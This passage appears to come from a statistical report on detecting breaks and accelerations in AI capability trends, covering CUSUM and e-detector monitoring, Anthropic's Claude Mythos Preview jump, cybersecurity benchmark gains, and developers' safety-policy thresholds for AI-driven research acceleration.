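Someone who already thinks an acceleration is fairly likely will find the same alarm much more convincing than a sceptic will. Lowering the false positive rate to 5% would make the alarm more convincing to both. Catching the 10% of real accelerations that the detector misses would help far less, raising the 21% only to 23%.

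### A second signal

Ho and colleagues recommend combining the detector with other evidence. This helps less if that evidence tends to be wrong at the same time as the detector.

| Second signal, after a first alarm | Probability of a real acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Independent, equally good, also raises an alarm | 38% |
| Independent, catches 80% with 10% false positives, also raises an alarm | 68% |
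| Equally good but repeats most of the first signal's errors, also raises an alarm | 24% |
| Independent, equally good, stays silent | 4% |

In the fourth row, the second signal follows the first in 95% of real accelerations and 80% of false alarms, so it adds almost no evidence that an acceleration is real.

Unfortunately, most of the available pairs are close to that row. METR's time horizon and the capability index cover many of the same models, and both include software tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found the 2024 speed-up focus on mathematics and programming, so they could all be wrong at the same time.

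Evidence other than benchmark scores, such as records of how long research projects take, would provide a more independent signal. METR's survey gives a sense of how much other kinds of evidence could shift forecasts. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, which is about as strong an update as one alarm from the detector. The experts' median hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%.

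Two signals can also give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn found a break on TasteVal in December 2025, but the slope of the ECI's frontier did not change, which is evidence against a general acceleration around that time.

### Looking again after every release

Ho and colleagues call their detector ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving over time. The break tests described earlier, such as the supremum test, correct for searching over many dates but not for repeating the search whenever a new model comes out.

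In the simplest case, a 5% significance test of an average is repeated after each equal-sized batch of new data. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that tests designed for a fixed dataset are therefore unsuitable for monitoring. They add that if the monitoring never stops, such a test will report a nonexistent break with probability one.

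They proposed tests that control the total chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The analyst compares each new result with a boundary that accounts for all later checks. In their simulations, the tests kept the false alarm rate under control and detected large and small changes at different speeds. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds for long series.

Such a test can be slow to detect a late change, because the many observations from before the change dilute the new ones. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) developed versions that use only a moving window of recent data, and these did better on late changes in their simulations.

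All of these tests need a baseline. In the approach that Chu and colleagues inspired, analysts estimate the normal trend from a calibration period known or assumed to be free of breaks (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020). For AI, the natural choice of calibration period begins in September 2024, after the last known break, and contains only 13 reasoning records up to June 2026.

### CUSUM, a running total of surprises

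CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard monitoring method that comes from quality control in factories. The lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, trace it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Factories use it to catch small, lasting shifts that no single measurement would reveal. For an upward change, the formula is

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ − *k*)

*Z*ₙ is how far the newest score lies above the old trend, in standard deviations, and *C* starts at 0. The chart raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting *k* from each *Z*ₙ before adding it to *C* pulls the total down when the trend hasn't changed, so chance high scores seldom add up to a false alarm. Resetting *C* to zero whenever it would fall below zero discards old evidence that progress was normal. The best *k* is half the shift that the analyst wants to catch, so the common choice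 of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

The next table applies this to eight invented record models, released two months apart. The old trend is 15 points a year and the scores scatter by 2 points. The pace doubles to 30 points a year immediately after model 5.

| Model | Points above the old trend | *Z* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
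| 4 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −2.4 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 2.80 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 3.50 | 5.55 |

With a threshold of 3.5, the alarm comes at model 8, six months after the break. To date the change, the analyst finds the last model where *C* was zero, model 5, and takes model 6 as the first one affected, which is correct in this case.

The alarm means only that scores no longer follow the old trend. A one-time jump of 3.75 points, with no change in slope, would also raise *C* above 3.5 at the third model after the jump. The analyst still has to fit a slope to the later models' scores to tell a jump from an acceleration.

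It also matters that the inputs are deviations from a trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies CUSUM after the fact to a different quantity, the share of variation in scores on four benchmarks that a single general factor explains. It finds a change in early 2024 (*p* = 0.004), using a permutation test that shuffles the order of the values 10,000 times. The paper cautions that this test does not distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change. For example, the test would report a highly significant break in the numbers 1 to 10, even though they rise steadily, because only 0.8% of random orders produce a running total of deviations from the average as extreme as theirs.

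### Trading delay for false alarms

The usual measure of false alarms in CUSUM is the average run length, the average number of observations before the chart raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For *k* = 0.5 it becomes

average run length ≈ 2 × (e^(*h* + 1.166) − *h* − 2.166)

Every 0.7 added to *h* roughly doubles the time between false alarms, while the detection delay grows much more slowly. The table assumes six records a year and a scatter of 2 points, as in the invented series. The delays it lists are for the case where the random errors are zero.

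| Threshold *h* | Records between false alarms | Years between false alarms | Delay if the pace rises from 15 to 30 | Delay if it rises from 15 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 8 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2.8 | 100 | 17 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3.5 | 200 | 33 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4.4 | 500 | 83 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 167 | 6 months | 12 months |

Going from the first row to the last makes false alarms 20 times rarer but delays detection by two to four months. The delay is worth accepting for most purposes, though perhaps not for someone who fears that capability could grow severalfold in that time.

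With the threshold of 3.5, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 3%. If the chart catches 90% of real accelerations within the year, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to 77%, compared with 21% for Ho and colleagues' detector.

These run lengths assume independent errors and a known trend, so results from real AI data would be less clean. Bourazas shows that if each deviation includes half of the previous one, the average run length for the threshold of 3.5 falls from 200 observations to 38. At six records a year, a false alarm would occur about every six years, and an alarm would raise the 10% only to about 41%. The standard remedy is to model the dependence and apply CUSUM to what remains, but a dozen records are too few to estimate the dependence well.

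A wrong baseline can also cause a false alarm. A line through all the overall records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rises 12.4 points a year, while the reasoning records rise about 14.1. If an analyst used the first slope as the baseline and the frontier continued at the second, the chart would raise an alarm after 22 months, although the pace had not changed.

### Guarantees for short series

Anytime-valid methods are a newer alternative whose false alarm guarantees do not depend on long series. Analysts can check the data as often as they like and stop at any point. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents such a method for detecting changes and explains that it can be understood as gambling.

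Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each release with one dollar and bets that the score will be above the old trend. All earlier gamblers bet everything they have left in the same way. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the gamblers' combined wealth *M* is on average no greater than the number of dollars they brought. For any rule about when to stop, this means

average *M* at the stopping time ≤ average number of releases until then

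Suppose the rule is to raise an alarm when *M* reaches 200. Then *M* is at least 200 when the alarm is raised, so the average number of releases before a false alarm is also at least 200. This argument holds for short series as well as long ones.

In the invented series, we can use bets suited to a shift of one standard deviation. Each release then changes the gamblers' wealth as follows:

*M*ₙ = e^(*Z*ₙ − 0.5) × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

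The total is 1.3 after model 5, 2.9 after model 6, 39 after model 7 and 803 after model 8. It passes 200 at model 8, which is also where the CUSUM chart passes its threshold.

These bets assume that errors follow a bell curve with a known spread. Shin and colleagues show how to design bets that need much weaker assumptions, such as errors that stay within known limits. The observations need not be independent or follow the same distribution. But while the trend is unchanged, no bet may be favourable to the gambler on average, whatever the earlier results were. If one lucky base model leads to several high scores in a row, the gambler can profit without any change in the trend, and the guarantee fails.

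Weaker assumptions also require more data. Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and they set the threshold so that false alarms are at least 1,000 games apart on average. The method detects the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after its star player, LeBron James, returned. A team plays 82 regular-season games a year. At the recent rate, AI models would take about 12 years to set that many frontier records.

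## One model far above the trend: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview landed so far above Anthropic's own capability trend that the company felt obliged to explain it. The model's *System Card* (2026) reported that the trend had bent upwards, with a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3. Only a small group of partners got access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity work, so few outsiders could test it. The models that followed are the best evidence of what kind of break it was.

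### Anthropic's private version of the index

Anthropic used Epoch AI's ECI code and added its own test results to make an index it calls the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. It uses the same method as the ECI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both.

Even so, scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable. Only a few benchmarks have results for both Anthropic's models and other companies' models, and only these connect the two halves of the data. Claude Opus 4.7 scores about 154 on the AECI but 157 on the public index, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

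Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It kept the mix it already tracks internally, which avoids picking tests to suit the result. But a company probably tracks the skills it is trying to improve, so an index built from those tests could show its models improving faster than a neutral index would. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could help estimate its score precisely.

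To look for an acceleration, Anthropic used a two-piece fit similar to that of Ho and colleagues. It took each model's best configuration, kept only the models that beat all earlier Anthropic models, and calculated the slope ratio for breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Its chart gives these slopes for two of them:

| Breakpoint | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
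|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same scores. Moving the breakpoint by a single model more than doubles the apparent acceleration.

### Why the last point counts for so much

Suppose a company releases nine record models, three months apart. The first eight lie exactly on a line that rises 15 points a year, and the ninth is 6 points above it. The later segment starts at the breakpoint and ends at model 9.

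| Breakpoint | Models in the later segment | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 5 | 5 | 19.8 | 1.3 |
| Model 6 | 4 | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| Model 7 | 3 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Model 8 | 2 | 39.0 | 2.6 |

For *m* evenly spaced models, *h* years apart, a last model that lies *d* points above the line adds

extra slope = 6*d* / (*h* × *m* × (*m* + 1))

A model at the end of a segment affects the slope most, especially if the segment has few other models. If the segment has only two models, the slope is the last gain divided by the time it took. A later breakpoint leaves fewer ordinary models to offset the unusual one, so the ratio grows even though the evidence is the same.

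Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, a shorter final gap than in the example. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the earlier slope at 13.6 points a year from eight record models, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the slope from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 13.6 + 5.8/(61/365), or about 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the earlier slope. The first card's ratio was 4.3, and the two differ partly because Anthropic re-estimates all scores whenever it updates the index. The estimate of the earlier slope had changed from 15.7 to 13.6 in nine days.

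Small errors in the last score change the ratio a lot. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The ratio would be 2.4 at the bottom of that interval and 5.3 at the top.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than results from two independent sets would. For a simple average, the spread between 80% samples is half the true uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Doubling the interval here to correct for this would widen it to more than six points either way, about as much as the jump itself, although some of that error would affect neighbouring models too.

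The more tightly the earlier models fit the line, the more surprising a point 5.8 above it would be if the trend had not changed. On the public index, Anthropic's records scatter by about 2 points. If the eight AECI records did the same and were evenly spaced, the forecast for a ninth would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Mythos Preview would then be 2.3 standard errors above the forecast, just short of the 5% threshold of 2.4 for so few models. With a scatter of 1 point, it would be 4.6 standard errors above, which would be very hard to dismiss. Anthropic argues that its trend had been steady enough for a real departure to show, which is plausible. But a departure by one model is evidence about that model's level and provides almost no evidence about the slope to come. Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would continue.

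### Nine days later

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and scored about 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic considered normal variation. It did not change the published slope ratios, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not set a record.

The record rule discards a model that falls back to the old line, even though such a model is evidence against a faster trend. Including Opus 4.7 in the later segment lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 2.2. There is a case for leaving it out, since Anthropic treats Mythos as a separate class above Opus, and a trend in the company's best models shouldn't fall because it also sells a smaller one. It is better to examine the two classes separately, because the possible explanations of the jump predict different results for each.

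| Reading | Later Opus models | Later Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky or inflated score | On the old line | Back towards the old line |
| Larger model, same methods | On the old line | Old slope, from a higher level |
| Better method, used once | Up to the higher level once they adopt it | Old slope, from a higher level |
| Start of a faster trend | Further and further above the old line | Further and further above the old line |

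The second and third readings are both level shifts. A narrow acceleration is the case in the last row, with the added condition that rival developers continue at their old pace.

Opus 4.7 is evidence against the explanation that Anthropic found a better method that immediately helped all its models. But it is a poor test of whether Mythos Preview had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Staff got wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview only on 24 February, seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before they had that access.

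### The models that followed

Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5 on a smaller set of 11 evaluations, between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). The company considers Opus 4.8 on trend too. The next table covers the rest of the series. Its last column extends the old trend line, starting 5.8 points below Mythos Preview and rising 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Released, 2026 | AECI | 95% interval | Points above the old line |
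|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | late July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 3.4 |

Mythos 5 fits a level shift almost perfectly. It gained 2.4 points in nine weeks, or 13.8 points a year, nearly the same pace as before the jump. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had moved up by the size of the Mythos Preview jump, and that compounding gains would have carried Mythos 5 further from the line. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, and it relied partly on evidence from Anthropic.

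Opus 5 was later the first Opus model above the old line, and it scored as high as Mythos 5. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not read it as a further change of slope. A pure size effect now looks less likely, unless Opus 5 was much larger than earlier Opus models, which its price does not suggest. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that it costs half as much as Claude Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5. The simplest explanation is that whatever produced the jump reached the cheaper models a few months later.

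By September the lead over the old line had shrunk. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as roughly on the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview, as does *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. But the index rose only 3.1 points in the 147 days from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, or 7.6 points a year. A one-time jump that left the old slope unchanged predicts 164.4 for September, and a slope that doubled in April predicts 169.9. The actual score of 162.0 is below both, and even the top of its interval is below the doubled-slope prediction. At 67 points a year, the pace that gave the ratio of 4.3, Mythos 5.1 would have scored 186.

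These comparisons are rough because the cards use different sets of evaluations and each refit can change the older scores. They are still enough to reject the most dramatic reading of April's data. From April to September, Anthropic's own index fits a level shift better than a faster trend.

This seems to conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Part of the conflict comes from where METR puts the break. The Mythos jump falls about halfway through the year after October 2025. If the models are evenly spaced, a jump of size *L* in the middle of a segment *W* years long raises the fitted slope by 1.5 × *L*/*W*, so a jump of 5.8 points would add 8.7 points a year. The slope would appear to rise from 13.6 to 22.3 points a year, a ratio of 1.6, even if the pace was the same before and after the jump. METR's estimate from public models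 alone was about 1.7.

The autumn result is harder to explain as a one-time level shift. Claude Fable 5.2 stood about six points above the public trend, and if that gap is real and not a product of Epoch AI's new method, it is about the size of the first jump, which came seven months earlier. One jump doesn't change the long-run slope, but a jump of six points every seven months would add about ten points a year, which amounts to a faster trend. Two jumps don't establish that pattern, and one more release cycle would be far more informative than any refit of the old scores.

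### Far above whose trend?

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. Outsiders usually compare it with the best models from any company, which makes it look much less exceptional. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI progress, judged from the public ECI that Mythos was not far off trend. Naam had an AI model convert Anthropic's score to the public scale and also found a less impressive jump, but at least one score in the conversion doesn't match the published figure.

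Both comparisons can be right. Anthropic was between five and six points behind the industry's trend line in August 2025, so a jump of that size would bring it level with the line. Claude Fable 5 reached the line in June, when it came within half a point of the score predicted from earlier reasoning records.

The Opus models released just before and after the jump also look normal on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's February model scores 156, and Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, scores 157, a gain slightly below trend.

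A forecaster of overall AI progress should therefore give the jump little weight, at least up to June, because it moved Anthropic to a level the industry was reaching anyway. The jump matters more to someone watching for a narrow acceleration, since an acceleration by a developer that starts behind looks at first like catching up. But Anthropic's summer models, which came after it had caught up, were unremarkable.

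### A bigger jump in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. On it, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a trend that had been linear since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This trend includes models from all companies, so Anthropic catching up to its competitors can't explain Mythos Preview's lead.

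Some sceptics had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes part of this disagreement to differences between two versions of the model. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the April version on simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. It completed the whole attack on one network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because AISI did not publish the average number of steps completed, so the index may understate the jump.

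There are other reasons for some caution. Much of the rise comes from four groups of tests, including the new benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and scores on many of the older tests were already close to the maximum. The gap may therefore have opened before harder tests made it visible. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known weakness, not how well it finds new ones.

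The evidence for a break in finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but such counts can rise steeply when only the search budget changes. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability.

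A model can be far above the trend in one skill but near it in general, partly because a general index averages many skills. Suppose cybersecurity makes up a tenth of the index, and a model is seven months ahead there and exactly on trend elsewhere. At 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points, so the general score rises by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, which is too small to detect in a single score.

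Long tasks also magnify small gains in reliability. If an exploit takes ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole attack from 11% to 60%. A moderate gain in reliability would look like a sudden new ability, even without any special improvement in hacking.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows that specialisation matters too. The models tried to turn known crashes in version 147 into working exploits. Each model had 250 trials, with some of the browser's defences removed.

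| Model | AECI | Trials with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 52.4% |

The first two models differ by less than three points on the general index but eightfold in exploits, which could happen if a small advantage multiplies over many steps. Opus 5 doesn't fit that explanation, because it has the highest general score of the four but produced fewer exploits than either Mythos model. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are less than a point apart on the general index, so anyone relying on it would miss their difference in exploits, which is the difference that matters most to a software company.

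### Anthropic's explanation and the doubts about it

Anthropic says the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them much. The company calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to support in public, because the advance is secret. External reviewers received more detail.

Anthropic adds that the slope measures how much earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, not how much Mythos Preview can help build its successors. When Anthropic staff checked early reports of major research contributions by the model, they found that the contributions were smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

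These arguments are about whether AI caused the jump, and they don't establish what did. Outside analysts have suspected an unusually large training run, which would fit a new class of model above Opus. A new method would also produce a level shift, so the later scores can't distinguish between the two, and Anthropic hasn't published the details that could. The difference matters for forecasting because a research group that found one good method may soon find another, while a large increase in size is hard to repeat.

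The weakest part of Anthropic's case is its estimate of how much faster staff work. In a survey, technical staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average, compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimates that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress, because research also needs computing power. In Cotra's simple model, a ninefold gain would be enough for a doubling, and a fourfold gain would already make progress 1.5 times as fast. Both calculations put the effect of Mythos Preview below a doubling, but by very different margins, and neither rests on good measurements.

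*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* observes that Anthropic treats a model's AECI score as a sign of both whether earlier models sped up research and whether the new one will. But Anthropic's first card explained why the score can't settle the second question. If Mythos Preview began to speed up research when staff got it in late February, the effect would be small in a model released in June and larger in one trained over the summer. By September, Anthropic still saw no AI-driven doubling of its pace, but it said it was less confident than before, partly because of what it called early signs of potential acceleration.

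## From a faster trend to a claim about takeoff

Takeoff is only one possible explanation of a trend break. More computing power, a new training method, more staff or more computation per answer can also make a capability index climb faster. A claim about takeoff needs evidence that AI systems are speeding up the research behind their successors, and that this effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

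Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the stronger condition self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI systems make progress speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because progress could still slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

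### How large each rival cause would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough estimate of how much each input would have to grow to double the pace of progress. Across models, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used in training doubles. They assume that it rises by the same amount when a better algorithm halves the computing power needed. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these should raise the ECI by about 17 points a year, close to the measured 15.

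For computing power alone to add another 15 points a year, training runs would have to grow about 45-fold a year. No developer could keep that up for long, because the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year. A single jump needs much less computing power. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points over Anthropic's old line would take about 2.4 times the computing power that the trend predicts. A big training run is therefore a much better explanation for a level shift than for a lasting change of slope.

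Hiring has an even smaller effect. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and frontier companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year. If research effort grows in proportion to what companies spend on each input, increasing staff sixfold a year instead of threefold would add about 1.5 points a year.

A new training method can change both the level and the slope of the capability trend, as reasoning models probably did in 2024. The size of this effect has no simple limit, so timing and breadth matter more.

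| Cause | When the trend bends | Which developers speed up | Later slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power in training | When the larger model comes out | Those that can afford the chips | Back to the old slope, unless training runs keep growing faster than before |
| New training method | With the first model that uses it | One at first, then those that copy it | Steeper until the method stops producing gains |
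| More staff | Gradually, some time after the hiring | Those that hired | Slightly steeper while hiring stays fast |
| More computing power per answer | At once, even for existing models | Any that raise their settings | Back to the old slope, unless spending keeps growing |
| AI-driven research | Some months after staff get a strong model | First those with the best internal models | Steeper, and still rising if the feedback is strong enough |

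The rows are not fully separate. Better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips train better models. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI did no research, so tracing a break to computing power would not rule out feedback.

AI-driven research can also produce a break that fades. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total required would only halve, which is worth 4.5 ECI points. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and in benchmark data it would look like a level shift.

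### Where developers draw the line

In their safety policies, the three largest developers cite the pace of progress as a sign that they need stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording in July 2026.

| Developer | Policy version | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Capabilities progress, or Anthropic expects them to progress, at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling |
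| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | A model causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | A model has helped to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |

Anthropic takes a doubled rate to mean two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, normal progress is ninefold a year and doubled progress is 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. Rodriguez confirms in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic still used this standard when METR published its assessment in November.

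All three conditions require AI to have contributed to the faster pace, but they set different standards of proof. Anthropic requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, while OpenAI requires that its model cause the improvement. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't check whether it has met its condition.

### Five times the trend for three months

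Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum rule that all three developers could accept. They start from the extra progress that a faster pace produces. If a company moves at *m* times its normal pace for *y* years, it gains

extra progress = (*m* − 1) × *y* years of normal progress

Anthropic's doubled pace, held for a year, gives one extra year. OpenAI's fivefold pace gives one extra year after only three months, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. OpenAI requires the pace to last "several months", and Anterola and colleagues read this as three, which makes the two standards equal in total. They then adopt the fivefold version:

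*r* = (score of the new model − score of an earlier model) / years between them

A company crosses the threshold if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5, where *r*₀ is the slope of a fixed baseline period. The two models must also be at least three months apart, and each must have set a record for the company when it came out.

They apply the rule to Mythos Preview, using scores read from the chart in Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before it. The baseline is the rise in scores from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

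- Recent pace: (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year
- Baseline: (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview is far below the threshold of 5. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 and ignoring the three-month minimum still gives only 3.29.

The observed speed is well above double the baseline, but Anthropic's own standard requires a year at double speed. In 134 days, the company gained about 10 points more than the baseline predicts, or 0.6 years of extra progress. At that pace, gaining a full extra year would have taken about seven months in total, but progress in Anthropic's next models was much closer to the earlier rate.

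The more serious problem is that a doubling of the pace can never trigger the fivefold rule, however long it lasts. After three years at double pace, a company would be three years ahead of its old trend, but every three-month comparison would still give a ratio of about 2. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic amounts to 0.9 years of extra progress in a year, which is close to Anthropic's threshold, but the ratio is far below 5. A rule that added up extra progress over any period of up to a year would catch both a short fivefold speedup and a sustained doubling.

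The fivefold rule is also stricter than OpenAI's own example suggests. Epoch AI scores o3 4.4 points above o1. In OpenAI's example, a fifth of the 2024 time is four weeks, and gaining 4.4 points in four weeks is a pace of 57 points a year. With Anthropic's baseline, the rule requires 82 points a year, or more than 20 points in three months. The industry took 14 months to gain about that much, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

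### Testing the rule

The baseline has to stay fixed. If a company's pace doubles every year, an analyst who compares each year with the one before will always get a ratio of 2. The ratio to a fixed starting pace passes 5 after about two years and four months.

Even a fixed baseline requires choosing a period. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024, most of which came before the 2024 break. This choice could decide the result for Mythos Preview.

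| Baseline | Slope, points a year | Ratio for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's eight record models before Mythos Preview | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Industry frontier before April 2024, on the public ECI | 8.3 | 5.3 |

The last row mixes two versions of the index and compares one company with the whole industry, so it does not apply the rule fairly. But it does show that 2.7 can count as a breach if the baseline is slow enough.

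Each pace also depends on only two scores. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview is 6.6 points wide. If the score for Opus 4.5 is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the ratio of 2.66 could be from about 1.9 to 3.4. That range excludes a ratio of 5, but it includes values below 2, so it doesn't confirm that the pace had doubled.

Score errors are very unlikely to cause a false alarm, because a breach requires about 16 points of progress beyond the baseline, nearly seven times the standard error of the difference between two models. The break detector, by contrast, gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated cases. A doubling that lasts a full year requires the same 16 points, so the stricter ratio doesn't protect any better against noise. A real one-time jump of 16 points would trigger both rules, because two scores cannot show whether the new slope will last.

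Developers can also influence the result by choosing when to release a model. If a model gains 21 points in 92 days, the ratio is 5.1. Releasing it three days later lowers the ratio to 4.9. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when training ended, but companies don't always publish that date, so the researchers suggest that outside auditors might need to check it.

By the time the rule detects a fivefold pace, a company has already made 15 months of normal progress in three months. The new model's own contribution to research comes even later. Anterola and colleagues regard this delay as a reason for companies to accept the rule, because it makes a breach hard to dispute, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a warning of takeoff.

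The rule also doesn't measure how widespread an acceleration is, because it compares each company only with its own past. If every developer tripled its pace, none would cross the threshold, and the rule would miss an industry-wide acceleration. A lagging developer could cross it just by catching up. After September 2025, Meta's best score rose by 25.4 points a year, compared with 4.1 in the year before. With that earlier year as the baseline, Meta's ratio would be 6.2, although its best model was still well behind the frontier. The proposed 2024 baseline would avoid this error, since Meta was improving much faster then. A second ratio for the whole industry would help distinguish an industry-wide acceleration from one company catching up.

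The calculation does not identify a cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also risen faster and whether spending on computing power has changed. They also say a fivefold pace would call for stronger safeguards whatever the cause, because the other risks from AI would grow faster too.

### A doubled pace without takeoff

To judge whether AI-driven research could sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

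loop strength = return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimate uses a return of 1. The last term is 6.5, the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1, so one extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

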